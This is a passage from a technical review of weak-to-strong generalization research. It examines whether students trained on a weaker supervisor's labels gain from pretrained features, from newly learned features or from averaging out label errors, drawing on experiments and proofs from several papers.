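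The fine-tuned model's own output is worse than its features allow, because its last layer learned from the weak labels. Burns and colleagues therefore suggest first fine-tuning on weak labels to make the concept more linear, then applying a simpler method based on probes. Fitting the probe to the same weak labels would probably gain little, because the fine-tuned model's last layer is already a linear readout trained on those labels. The method would need another way to find the better readout without true labels.

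The averages come without any measure of spread, so they don't show how widely the effect holds. Fine-tuning could have improved the features by six points on every task, or by eighteen points on a third of the tasks and not at all on the rest.

The comparison also covers only the final activations. Fine-tuning may just carry information forward from a middle layer that already represented it linearly. In that case the final activations would improve without the network as a whole representing anything new.

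The five conditions also don't separate the effect of the weak labels from the effect of further training on text from the task. A different experiment by Burns and colleagues suggests that such text can help without labels. Before weak-to-strong training on the ChatGPT preference data, they trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This raised PGR by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points, even though they gave the ceiling model the same extra training. They caution that people or stronger models may have written some of the replies, so the text itself could have added knowledge. Still, some of the six points on the language tasks might come from exposure to the questions rather than from the supervisor's answers.

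### A parallel in image classifiers

Burns and colleagues relate their result to *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022), a paper on image classifiers that learn shortcuts. In one of its datasets, Waterbirds, the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds in pictures of birds pasted onto backgrounds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on these images reached an average accuracy of 98.1%, weighted by how common each combination of bird and background was in training. It reached only 74.9% on the worst combination because it relied heavily on the background.

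Kirichenko and colleagues then discarded the last layer, froze the rest of the network and fitted a new last layer on a small set in which all four combinations were equally common. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9%. They did the same on CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits. The task is to recognise blond hair, and only about 1% of the training images show blond men. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. In both cases the network's output was badly biased, but its features still contained the information an unbiased classifier needed.

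One experiment used a more extreme version of Waterbirds, with no training images in which the bird and background didn't match. The background alone was therefore enough to fit the training data. The network got only 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test images. When the backgrounds in the test images were replaced with plain grey, the same network got 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds.

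These results alone don't reveal whether the useful features came from fine-tuning or survived from pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues also tried each source separately and fitted the same kind of balanced last layer each time:

| Training before the new last layer | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Skewed task data only | 53.9% | 85.0% |
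| ImageNet, then skewed task data | 92.9% | 88.3% |

The first row corresponds to the ground-truth probe in the language experiment and the last row to the combined condition. Fine-tuning on skewed data added about 4 points on Waterbirds and 15 on CelebA. Fine-tuning the whole pretrained network on the small balanced set instead gave 89.3% and 84.4%, so the larger skewed set appears to have produced better features than the balanced one.

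The parallel is limited because the labels in the earlier work are correct and only the mix of images is skewed, although Burns and colleagues describe those networks as trained on "biased supervision". A waterbird in front of a forest is still labelled a waterbird, so the example trains the network to rely on the bird rather than the background. A weak supervisor that relied on the background would label it a landbird. The background would then predict every label, the bird would predict fewer of them, and training could weaken the bird feature, so such errors are a greater threat to the features than anything in the Waterbirds experiment.

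A good score from a new last layer also doesn't prove that the preceding training taught the feature. In another test, Kirichenko and colleagues stacked a handwritten 0 or 1 on top of a picture of a coat or a dress and made the clothing the true label. They trained a network on the digits alone, then fitted a new last layer to the combined pictures. The new layer identified the clothing with 92.1% worst-group accuracy. Features learned for one task can also work for another, so a comparison needs a baseline such as the 72% probe.

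Fitting the last layer on clean data may not remove the shortcut either. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied the method to medical data and found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Building a feature that the supervisor lacks

The image results don't show whether training on a limited supervisor's labels can create a feature that the supervisor lacks. Oh and colleagues prove that it can, in a small network with no pretraining. They train only the first layer of a two-layer student and keep the second fixed. This is the reverse of probing, so any gain must come from changes in the features.

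Each input in their setting has three patches in random order, two containing signals related to the label and one containing noise. Easy signals have a fixed pattern for each class. Hard signals can appear as either a vector $\nu$ or its negative $-\nu$ within the same class. The supervisor is linear, so its responses to $\nu$ and $-\nu$ are opposite, and it is right exactly half the time on inputs with only hard signals. The student can use one filter for $\nu$ and another for $-\nu$ because its ReLU activation sets negative responses to zero, which keeps the two filters' responses from cancelling.

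The inputs that matter most contain both an easy signal and a hard one. The supervisor recognises the easy signal and labels nearly all of these inputs correctly, so the student repeatedly sees the hard signal with the right label. On inputs that contain only hard signals, the supervisor guesses, so about half the labels are wrong, and the effects of the right and wrong labels roughly cancel out. The student can thus learn the hard signal from the first group and use it to classify the second.

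When data are scarce, success depends on the size of the ratio

$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d}$$

where $n$ is the number of weakly labelled examples, $p_b$ is the share that contain both kinds of signal, $\|\nu\|$ is the strength of the hard signal, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $d$ is the number of dimensions in each patch. Above a certain constant, the student's error becomes very small even if it fits every weak label. Below another constant, the student keeps making errors on a fixed fraction of the hard inputs. In the simulation by Oh and colleagues, the ratio works out at about 0.5 with 75 examples and 13.5 with 2,000. The supervisor's accuracy was 85.1%. The student stayed close to that with 75 examples and exceeded it with 2,000.

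They also tried a modified version of MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They placed two digits of the same parity side by side and surrounded them with noise. The task was to classify the digits as odd or even. To create hard signals, they dimmed the digits 4 to 9 to 2% of their normal brightness. A convolutional student trained on 1,000 weakly labelled images reached 88.3% accuracy, compared with 85.9% for its supervisor. With 500 images the student did worse than its supervisor, and with 2,500 it did better by less than a percentage point. This rise and fall in the student's advantage matches the theory, but the students' results had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4.0 points across runs, and there were only five runs for each training set size.

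The proof shows how a student can learn something its supervisor doesn't know. The student learns it from the inputs, and the supervisor only has to label enough of the right inputs correctly. Language tasks may or may not contain many such inputs, and a language model also starts from features shaped by pretraining.

### Finding a direction after pretraining

Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, include pretraining in a simple form. Their example is holding a conversation in an unfamiliar language. This takes reasoning, which is hard to learn but useful for many tasks, and vocabulary and grammar, which are easier but specific to that language. In the mathematical version, each skill is one direction in the input space, and the label is

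$$y=\sigma_e(\beta_e\cdot x)+\sigma_h(\beta_h\cdot x)$$

with an easy direction $\beta_e$ and a hard direction $\beta_h$ at right angles to it. The functions $\sigma_e$ and $\sigma_h$ determine how hard each direction is to find. The first gradient step on the inner layer mainly follows the average of label times input, and for normally distributed inputs this average is

$$\mathbb{E}[y\,x]=c_e\,\beta_e+c_h\,\beta_h,\qquad c=\mathbb{E}[z\,\sigma(z)]$$

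where $z$ is a standard normal variable. If $\sigma_e(z)=z$, then $c_e=1$. If $\sigma_h(z)=z^2-1$, then $c_h=\mathbb{E}[z^3-z]=0$, and the first step carries no information about the hard direction.

The teacher starts from random weights and takes one step on true labels, so it learns the easy direction but not the hard one. The student starts with weights already aligned with the hard direction. Moniri and Hassani prove that after one step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights also align with the easy direction and stay aligned with the hard one, so the student represents both skills.

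The weak labels change the student's features here, but the direction they add is the one the teacher already knew. The student's advantage over the teacher comes from the student's own pretraining. The theorem also covers only a single training step, and it describes which directions the weights align with, not the student's test error. Moniri and Hassani note that too much training on the teacher's labels could make the student forget the hard direction.

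Awano and Suzuki track many steps and assume less about pretraining. The true reward in their setting is a sum of contributions from several tasks, and each contribution depends on the input only through one direction. The strong model has groups of neurons for the different tasks. For the supervised task, pretraining supplies an $s$-dimensional subspace $V$ that contains the right direction $\theta$, but training still has to find $\theta$. In their simulation, the full space has $d=1024$ dimensions and $s=128$.

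A neuron that starts in a random direction within $V$ has an overlap of about $1/\sqrt{s}$, or 0.09, with $\theta$, compared with $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.03, in the full space. Training has to raise this overlap to nearly 1. In ordinary gradient training on the reward functions studied, an overlap of $z$ grows at a rate proportional to $z^{p-1}$, where $p$ is the degree of the function's lowest-order component and is greater than 2. With $p=4$ and $z=0.09$, this factor is only about 0.0007, so the overlap grows very slowly at first.

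They speed this up by transforming the weak model's output $r$ into $r e^{r}$ before using it as a label. For reward functions that are symmetric around zero, the overlap then grows by a constant percentage per step:

$$z_{t+1}\approx(1+c\,\eta)\,z_t$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a constant. Growth from $1/\sqrt{s}$ to a fixed size takes about $\log(s)/(2c\eta)$ steps. The student generates its own inputs, and the small fraction that fall outside $V$ can push the weights out of $V$. To control this, the proof requires a learning rate of at most about $s^{-3/2}$, so training takes about $s^{3/2}$ steps, ignoring logarithmic factors. For $s=128$ that is roughly 1,450, but the theorem gives only the growth rate, without the constants.

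The count doesn't increase with $d$, again ignoring logarithmic factors, so a good subspace from pretraining greatly reduces the search. For comparison, their bound for training the weak model on true rewards is about 130 million steps at these sizes with $p=4$, even when the weak model starts inside $V$. But that procedure uses inputs from the full space and untransformed labels, so the subspace accounts for only part of the difference.

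Awano and Suzuki also prove that the features for the remaining tasks change little if the neurons involved initially overlap little with $V$ and these tasks either have more neurons than the supervised task or count for less in the reward. Ordinary fine-tuning on true labels can instead move the neurons of a related task towards $\theta$, so that the model forgets that task. The two procedures again differ in their inputs and in the transformation as well as in who supplies the labels, so the theorem doesn't show that weak labels alone protect features.

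Preservation matters to their argument because they don't prove that the student overtakes its supervisor on the supervised task. The theorem guarantees finding $\theta$ only to an accuracy limited by the supervisor's own error. The student surpasses its supervisor in the sense that it learns the supervised task and still knows the other tasks, which the supervisor never knew. PGR instead measures improvement on the task that the supervisor labelled.

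Awano and Suzuki's experiments use only synthetic data with two tasks. They built the supervisor by adding noise to the true parameters instead of training it. Over 10,000 steps, the target neurons that started with enough overlap and suitable signs reached an alignment of about 0.95 with $\theta$, while neurons for the other task stayed at about 1.0 with their own direction. Under ordinary fine-tuning, the target neurons still hadn't converged after 20 million steps, and neurons for the other task had reached an alignment of about 0.8 with the wrong direction. Awano and Suzuki don't analyse training of the student's output layer, so they show which features the student acquires but not how accurate its final predictions would be.

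### Whether a changed feature is a new competence

Nearly all of this is compatible with the view that the competence comes from pretraining. If training finds a direction inside a subspace the model already had, then the direction was arguably there too, and the weak labels only helped to pick it out. Burns and colleagues describe their result similarly, saying that the concept became more linearly represented, and they don't claim that the model learned the concept from the weak labels.

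Moniri and Hassani also work out how much pretraining can help a student whose features never change. In another part of their paper, both models are linear regressions, and the student's regularisation favours a direction learned in pretraining. The difference between the student's error and the teacher's is then

$$\Delta-\zeta^2\,\Delta_\Gamma,\qquad \Delta_\Gamma\ge 0$$

where $\zeta$ is the correlation between the pretrained direction and the true one, and $\Delta$ is what the difference would be without that direction. When they tuned the teacher's regularisation optimally, students with a small $\zeta$ never beat it, but students with a large enough $\zeta$ did. Better pretraining was sufficient.

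A small example shows why the reply is hard to settle. Suppose that two entries of the activation vector are each 1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of each other, and that the correct answer is "yes" when they agree. A linear probe on these two entries can't use either one to predict the answer, even though together they determine it. If fine-tuning makes the model compute their product as a third entry, a probe can read the answer perfectly, even though the information was already in the model.

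A photograph's pixels contain the information needed to name what is in it, but neither the pixels nor an untrained network that passes them on has the ability to name it. The claim that a feature was "already there" therefore needs a limit on how much further learning is allowed. One reasonable measure is the amount of training required. Finding $\theta$ in a small subspace takes far fewer steps than finding it in the whole space, so pretraining deserves much of the credit, but the training still has to change the inner weights.

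The networks that Kirichenko and colleagues trained without ImageNet suggest that the relative value of pretrained and newly learned features depends on the task. On Waterbirds, which has only about 4,800 training images, features from ImageNet alone were far better than features learned from the task data alone, but on CelebA the task data alone did better. An equivalent test for language would train a randomly initialised copy of the strong model on the same weak labels and then fit a ground-truth probe to it, but Burns and colleagues don't include this condition. Their six-point gain is good evidence that fine-tuning on weak labels made the final layer easier for a linear probe to read, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from what the model had learned before and how much from what it learned from the new data.

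## The case that the gain comes from removing label errors

A student might also outperform its supervisor without any special knowledge of the task. When it fits one rule to thousands of labels, mistakes that follow no pattern largely cancel out, just as the average of many rough measurements is more accurate than most of them. On this view, the weak labels already contain the right rule in a noisy form, and the strong model helps mainly because it cannot reproduce the noise.

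A linear probe seems well suited to averaging out errors in the weak labels, since it can only draw one flat boundary through activation space. If averaging explains most of the gain, a probe that is more accurate than its supervisor is weak evidence about what the strong model has learned.

### How random errors cancel

Write the two possible answers as $+1$ and $-1$, and let $\eta(x)$ be the probability that the weak label for input $x$ is wrong. If the true answer is $y$, the weak label $\tilde y$ is on average

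$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\mid x]=(1-\eta(x))\,y-\eta(x)\,y=(1-2\eta(x))\,y$$

If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, $\eta$ is 0.3 for every input and the average label is $0.4y$. With squared loss, the best linear fit to $0.4y$ is 0.4 times the best linear fit to $y$. Given enough data, a probe trained on these labels therefore learns the same direction as one trained on the ground truth and gives the same answers, even though only 70% of its labels are correct.

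Majority voting works the same way. If five people answer a question independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 84% of the time. With eleven people it is right 92% of the time. A probe usually gets only one label per question, but it pools the labels of questions with similar activations.

How much data is enough depends on how many directions the probe can use. Suppose that a linear function of the activations gives the true answers exactly, and that we fit it by ordinary least squares to 13,000 labels, 30% of them flipped. The signal in the predictions has a mean square of $0.4^2=0.16$. The flips add noise with a mean square of about

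$$\frac{0.84\,d}{13{,}000-d-1}$$

where $d$ is the number of directions and 0.84 is the variance that the flips leave in each label. With 100 directions the noise is about 0.007, and practically every prediction has the right sign. With 4,000 directions it is about 0.37, and the student gets only about 74% right, hardly better than its labels. Averaging therefore needs a restricted student. The restriction can come from a small number of useful directions, from a penalty on the weights or from stopping early.

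### Errors that a probe can copy

A trained supervisor gives the same input the same label every time, so $\eta(x)$ is either 0 or 1. Its mistakes act like random errors only if the student can't tell the inputs the supervisor mislabels from the others.

Suppose that the entries of the activation vector $h$ are independent standard normal variables and that the true answer is the sign of $v_*\cdot h$, where $v_*$ has length 1. A supervisor that uses the sign of $v_w\cdot h$ instead, with $v_w$ at an angle of 54° to $v_*$, is also right 70% of the time. In this setting, least squares with unlimited data gives the average of label times activation, which is

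$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde y\,h]=0.4\sqrt{2/\pi}\;v_*\quad\text{(random flips)},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\tilde y\,h]=\sqrt{2/\pi}\;v_w\quad\text{(wrong direction)}$$

More data brings the student closer to the truth when the label errors are random flips, but closer to the supervisor when the supervisor uses the wrong direction, in which case the student's accuracy settles at 70%.

We therefore can't predict how much a student will gain from the supervisor's accuracy alone. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The cases differ only in whether the supervisors' largest errors lie in directions that the student can represent.

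The weak labels alone aren't enough to determine which case applies either. In the earlier two-input example, the weak labels and the trained student were the same for both sets of true labels, but the error fell with one set and rose with the other. Li and Cai prove that such cases can't always be distinguished, even with unlimited unlabelled data.

### Synthetic labels on SciQ

In the SciQ experiment described earlier, Burns and colleagues gave supervisors only the first $k$ activation entries. They tested the two kinds of error separately and also combined them by adding varying amounts of random noise to the labels of the supervisor that used the first 300 entries.

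| Weak labels | Result for the student |
|---|---|
| From a probe on the first $k$ entries | little improvement on the supervisor |
| True answers with random flips | far more accurate than its labels |
| From the probe on the first 300 entries, with random flips added | close to the accuracy of that probe before the flips |

The mixture is the most informative case because the student removed the flips but kept the mistakes of the 300-entry probe. Suppose, for example, that this probe were right 80% of the time and that the flips hit 20% of its labels. The labels would then be right $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of the time. A student that recovered the probe's original labels would be right 80% of the time, beating the labels it was trained on by 12 points without correcting any of the probe's mistakes.

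Even the students that could copy their supervisors exactly didn't quite do so. Burns and colleagues attributed this to the limited number of examples and the light L2 penalty in their logistic regression. So a student can drop a few systematic errors for the same statistical reasons that it drops random ones, but dropping them brought little improvement in this experiment.

The SciQ supervisors are an extreme case because the student had access to everything they used, in the same form. A separate small model has its own features, and its mistakes may be harder to predict from the strong model's activations. Burns and colleagues came closer to ordinary weak labels in another experiment on several language datasets. They flipped true labels until the accuracy matched that of a real weak model, and they varied which labels they flipped. In one version they flipped the labels of the longest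 questions, in another those of the shortest, and in others they chose examples by how confident the strong ceiling model was.

PGR varied widely between these versions, although the labels were equally accurate. When the flips were random, students often kept improving throughout training. When the labels on the longest questions were flipped, students soon learned the errors. With labels from a real weak model, they often improved at first, then began to learn its mistakes, so its errors were neither random nor as easy to learn as a rule about length.

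In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues wrote the weak label into the question itself, as the opinion of the person asking. The student could then fit its training labels by repeating that opinion. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. The student had the same pretraining in both cases, so its knowledge of the tasks wasn't enough to produce a gain, and the errors also had to be harder to learn than the correct answers.

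### Fitting every wrong label and still generalizing

The toy case by Xue and colleagues showed that averaging can work even when the student is able to fit the wrong labels. In *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, Wu and Sahai study a student that has more features than training examples and fits every weak label exactly, including the wrong ones. The student could also represent the supervisor perfectly. They chose this because a student that can't represent the supervisor's errors has an easier task. The student can still approach perfect accuracy on new inputs when its supervisor does little better than guess.

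They assume normally distributed features. In each model, a small group of favoured features varies more than the rest. The true label is the sign of one favoured feature, $x_*$. The weak model has a subset of the strong model's features and emphasises the favoured ones less. Both models use the smallest weights that fit their training labels exactly. The weak model trains on $n$ true labels, and the strong model trains on a larger number of hard labels from the weak model.

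After rescaling, the student's score for a new input is $\lambda x_*+g$, where $g$ is standard normal noise independent of $x_*$. Its accuracy is

$$\frac12+\frac1\pi\arctan\lambda$$

so $\lambda=0.1$ gives 53% and $\lambda=10$ gives 97%. The weak labels agree with the sign of $x_*$ slightly more often than chance. Because $x_*$ varies a lot in the strong model, a small weight on it has a large effect, so the smallest-weights rule uses it readily and the slight agreement adds up over many labels. As in the toy case, the student fits the errors mostly with features that have little effect on new inputs.

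For example, suppose both models have about $n^2$ features, of which about $\sqrt n$ are favoured. Let the favoured features account for a share $n^{-0.8}$ of the total variance in the strong model and $n^{-1.05}$ in the weak one. As $n$ grows, the supervisor's accuracy falls towards 50%. The student's accuracy does too if it has fewer than about $n^{1.15}$ weak labels. With more than that, up to the $n^{1.3}$ that the theorem covers, the student's accuracy approaches 100%. The theorem gives these rates but not the constants. In simulations with 50 true labels, though, the student's accuracy rose with the number of weak labels while the supervisor's accuracy stayed close to chance.

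The result is a strong example of error removal, but it still depends on pretraining. The student succeeds because its features emphasise the direction that determines the answer more than the supervisor's features do. If both models emphasised it equally, a supervisor at chance accuracy would produce a student at chance accuracy, so a model can't rise above chance by training on its own labels. Wu and Sahai also argue that the jump from chance to near-perfect accuracy requires this direction to line up with one of the strong model's high-variance directions. They expect that real tasks will rarely meet this condition and that accuracy will instead move from one intermediate level to another.

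They say their results also apply to probes if the activation vector has many more entries than there are training examples. The language experiments usually don't meet this condition, because their activation vectors have a few thousand entries and there are often more labels than that. Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once weak labels far outnumber features. They also expect it to do this with fewer labels if the supervisor relies on a wrong direction that the strong model emphasises moderately.

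### Noise in the supervisor's own training data

A supervisor's errors can be systematic in the features it uses but random with respect to the features a student uses. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the task of naming a car's brand from a photograph. A supervisor that judges by the car's shape learns from a small, noisy set of examples and picks up accidental associations between shapes and brands. A student that judges by the logo can't easily represent these associations, so the resulting mistakes act like independent label noise, which it can average out.

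Dong and colleagues make this precise for two linear regressions on fixed features. They assume that both sets of features can express the truth almost perfectly, so the supervisor's error comes almost entirely from random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the $n$ labels it learned from. This part of a model's error is its variance, the amount by which its predictions would change with a different training sample. For normally distributed weak features, they find

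$$\text{supervisor's variance}=\sigma^2\,\frac{d_w}{n}$$

$$\text{student's variance}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\Big(d_{s\wedge w}+\frac{d_s}{N}\,(d_w-d_{s\wedge w})\Big)$$

Here $d_w$ and $d_s$ are the numbers of directions that the weak and strong features occupy, $d_{s\wedge w}$ measures their overlap, and $N$ is the number of weak labels. The student inherits the noise in the overlap regardless of $N$. Outside the overlap, the noise shrinks in proportion to $d_s/N$.

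In their simulations, Dong and colleagues used $d_w=200$ and $d_s=100$ and varied the overlap. With 1,000 true labels and 10,000 weak ones, the formula puts the student's variance at about 7% of the supervisor's when the overlap is 10, and 57% when it is 90. Both sets of features can express the truth, so the student has no more information about it than the supervisor in either case. In the simulations with high overlap, the student beat its supervisor but not a strong model trained directly on the same noisy data as the supervisor.

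Dong and colleagues also tested the theory with real probes that estimated people's ages from photographs in the UTKFace dataset. The strong model was a CLIP vision transformer, which had learned from pairs of images and captions, and the weak models were five ResNet image classifiers. They froze all the models and trained linear probes on 20,000 images. PGR tended to be higher when the estimated overlap was a smaller share of the weak model's directions.

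However, the estimate of overlap is doubtful. The two models' activation vectors have different lengths and no shared coordinates, so Dong and colleagues matched them with a random matrix. This discards any information about which directions in one model correspond to which in the other. The estimate's expected value therefore depends only on the dimensions of the two spaces, not on whether the models represent the same things.

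In a more convincing test on the same images, they added random noise to the ages used for training, and PGR rose with the amount of noise. So at least some of a real weak-label probe's gain can come from averaging out noise in the supervisor's training data.

It is less clear how much this matters in the usual language experiments, where the supervisor learns from the dataset's own answers. Those answers may contain some annotation errors, but a small model also makes mistakes because its features don't capture what the question means. When Dong and colleagues reduced the noise in their simulations until it was about as large as the errors due to limited features, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

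### Untrained features and early stopping

If removing label errors is enough to produce a gain, the gain should be possible without pretraining. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) proves that it is. Both the supervisor and the student are two-layer networks with a random inner layer, and only the outer layer is trained. The student has many more units than the supervisor. It is a linear readout on random features, much like a probe on an untrained network, but it can still outperform the supervisor that labelled its data.

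The student has to stop training early. Gradient descent learns different parts of the labels at different speeds, depending on how strongly the features express them. If it starts from zero and the features express a component with strength $\lambda$, then after training for time $t$ it has learned the fraction

$$1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

of that component. Early in training the student has learned the strong components but not the weak ones. If the truth lies mostly in strong components and the supervisor's errors mostly in weak ones, stopping at the right time keeps the truth and leaves out most of the errors. With enough units and enough training the student learns everything and copies its supervisor.

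For example, suppose the true outputs have mean square 1 and a supervisor fitted by least squares has a squared error of 0.10. Its output is then 0.9 times the truth plus an unrelated error with mean square 0.09. Suppose also that the student's features express the truth with strength 1 and the unrelated error with strength 0.05. The student's squared error is then about 0.016 at $t=5$, but it rises to about 0.099 at $t=100$, which is almost the same as the supervisor's.

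Even perfect filtering would leave an error of 0.01 in this example, because the supervisor shrank the truth to 0.9 of its size and the student can't know that it should enlarge it again. This is the square of the supervisor's error. Medvedev and colleagues prove a similar limit for their setting:

$$\text{student's error}\;\ge\;\tfrac34\,(\text{supervisor's error})^2$$

The limit also holds for pretrained features with a linear head trained from zero, so it covers weak-label probes trained with squared loss. It allows large gains when the supervisor is already good, but much smaller ones when it is poor. An error of 0.1 could fall to 0.0075, while an error of 0.6 could fall only to 0.27. A yes-or-no classifier may improve by more than these figures suggest, because shrinking the true function toward zero doesn't change its sign. Oliveira and Paquette find that the student's error can scale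 as the square of the supervisor's with the common ReLU activation, if the random features behave statistically like normally distributed ones.

Restrictions other than early stopping can produce a gain. Zeinalpour and Najafi get one by limiting the number of weak labels. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) describes a limit on filtering in high-dimensional linear regression. The student can suppress the supervisor's noise in weak directions, but it can't recover parts of the truth that the supervisor's features leave out, because training on the weak labels makes it discard even information it could have learned.

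Medvedev and colleagues attribute the gain in their networks to the student's larger size. A gain alone therefore doesn't prove that pretraining gave the student knowledge of the task, but such knowledge could still account for most of the gain in real language models. Even random features have to express the truth more strongly than the errors to produce a gain, and it is far from obvious that an untrained language model's features would do this for questions about science or ethics. Probes on checkpoints from different stages of pretraining can test this directly.

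### Whether students copy real supervisors' mistakes

All these results depend on how the supervisor's errors relate to the student's features, and real supervisors make systematic errors. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) analyses a case in which misleading cues correlate with the right answers. Its theory includes a measure of how much the student learns about these cues from its supervisor, so the student can inherit systematic errors as well as random noise.

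One way to see how much students inherit is to count how often they agree with their supervisors. Let $a$ be the supervisor's accuracy, $c$ the share of its correct answers that the student also gives, and $e$ the share of its mistakes that the student repeats. For yes-or-no questions,

$$\text{student's accuracy}=ac+(1-a)(1-e),\qquad \text{agreement}=ac+(1-a)e$$

If the student removed every error and kept every correct answer, it would agree with its supervisor exactly as often as the supervisor is right. Burns and colleagues found that agreement was often noticeably higher than this after ordinary fine-tuning on the language tasks, chess and the preference data. This can happen only if the student repeats more mistakes than it loses correct answers. The student can still be a good deal more accurate than its supervisor. For example, suppose the supervisor is right 70% of the time on a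 two-class task ($a=0.7$), and the student keeps 95% of the correct answers ($c=0.95$) and repeats 60% of the mistakes ($e=0.6$). The student is then right 78.5% of the time.

Burns and colleagues also found that larger students repeated fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, even without early stopping and despite having more capacity to fit the labels. If errors disappeared because the student was too simple to express them, larger students should have repeated more of them. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretrained models have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited data. That supports error removal as a mechanism, but it makes pretraining an important part of the explanation.

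On a yes-or-no question, a student that disagrees with a wrong label is right. Finding that larger students repeat fewer of the supervisor's mistakes is therefore the same as finding that they are more accurate on the questions the supervisor gets wrong. Larger students might repeat fewer mistakes because the mistakes are hard to learn, or because these students represent the right answers more clearly.

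Burns and colleagues also changed the training loss to reward confident predictions, even those that contradict the supervisor. This reduced agreement, mainly because students repeated fewer mistakes. In a few settings agreement fell below the student's accuracy. Subtracting the two formulas gives

$$\text{accuracy}-\text{agreement}=(1-a)(1-2e)$$

so on yes-or-no questions this happens exactly when the student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker than the student, the new loss also reduced the advantage of stopping by true labels from about 15 percentage points of PGR to about 5. Both results suggest that ordinary weak-to-strong training leaves many removable errors in place.

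Burns and colleagues report agreement for probes only in the synthetic SciQ experiment. They report only accuracy for probes trained on the labels of real weak models, so their results don't show whether probes on larger models also repeat fewer of the weak models' mistakes.

The image experiment gives a lower limit on how many of AlexNet's mistakes the probes corrected. AlexNet misclassified 43.4% of the images, and the ViT-B/8 probe trained on its labels was 7.6 points more accurate. Even if that probe kept all of AlexNet's correct answers, it must have correctly classified about 18% of the images that AlexNet got wrong, assuming AlexNet's error rate was the same on the test images. For the ResNet-50 probe, the minimum is about 9%.

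These images could also help distinguish between the two reasons for disagreeing with a supervisor. ImageNet has a thousand classes, so a probe can avoid AlexNet's wrong answer and still be wrong. If a probe rarely repeated AlexNet's mistakes but often gave other wrong answers, it would be filtering out errors without identifying the right class.

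## How much of the gain the probe captures

The three explanations of the gain lead to different expectations about the probe. If pretraining has already encoded the competence linearly in the features, a probe should gain almost as much from weak labels as a fine-tuned model does. If fine-tuning first has to improve the features, the probe should gain much less. Error removal alone fits either result, since a probe may reproduce more or fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than a fine-tuned model does.

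Burns and colleagues point out that if a linear probe could roughly recover the best solution, researchers could focus on probing and have far fewer methods to search through.

### The probe's share of the gain

The most direct measure divides one gain by the other:

$$\text{probe's share}=\frac{\text{weak-label probe}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{weak-label fine-tuning}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

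All the terms are accuracies on true test labels, and both students must learn from the same weak labels. A share of 1 means the probe gains as much as fine-tuning. When fine-tuning beats the weak supervisor, the share is above 1 if the probe does better than fine-tuning and negative if the probe does worse than the supervisor.

As the earlier example showed, PGR can hide this difference when each method has its own ceiling. A second set of invented accuracies makes it possible to compare separate ceilings with a shared one:

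| Condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 60% |
| Weak-label probe | 66% |
| Ground-truth probe | 70% |
| Weak-label fine-tuning | 72% |
| Ground-truth fine-tuning | 80% |

Both PGRs are 0.60 (6/10 for the probe and 12/20 for fine-tuning), but the probe's share of the fine-tuning gain is 6/12, or 0.5. Measured against the fine-tuning ceiling, the probe's PGR is 6/20, or 0.30. When both PGRs use the same ceiling, dividing the probe's PGR by the fine-tuning PGR gives the share, because the denominators cancel.

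A low share can have two causes, and a little algebra separates them:

$$\text{probe's share}=\text{probe's own PGR}\times\frac{\text{ground-truth probe}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{weak-label fine-tuning}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

The fraction on the right is the share of the gain that a probe would capture with perfect labels. In the example it is 10/12, or 0.83, and multiplying it by 0.60 gives 0.5. Most of the shortfall here comes from the weak labels. In other cases, a probe trained on weak labels might do nearly as well as one trained on perfect labels and still capture little of the gain, because no linear readout of that layer could do much better.

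The share becomes unreliable when fine-tuning itself gains little. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, fine-tuned Qwen-14B on labels from two smaller models. They used SciQ and two reading tasks, BoolQ and CosmosQA. They tried ordinary cross-entropy and also the loss by Burns and colleagues that rewards confident predictions. Subtracting the supervisor's accuracy from the student's gives these gains in percentage points:

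| Supervisor | Task | Supervisor's accuracy | Gain with cross-entropy | Gain with confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | SciQ | 64.7% | 13.2 | 17.5 |
| GPT-2 | BoolQ | 64.9% | 1.0 | −2.7 |
| GPT-2 | CosmosQA | 67.2% | 4.8 | 6.2 |
| Qwen-1.8B | SciQ | 83.8% | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| Qwen-1.8B | BoolQ | 78.9% | 1.9 | 3.6 |
| Qwen-1.8B | CosmosQA | 79.1% | 2.2 | 2.2 |

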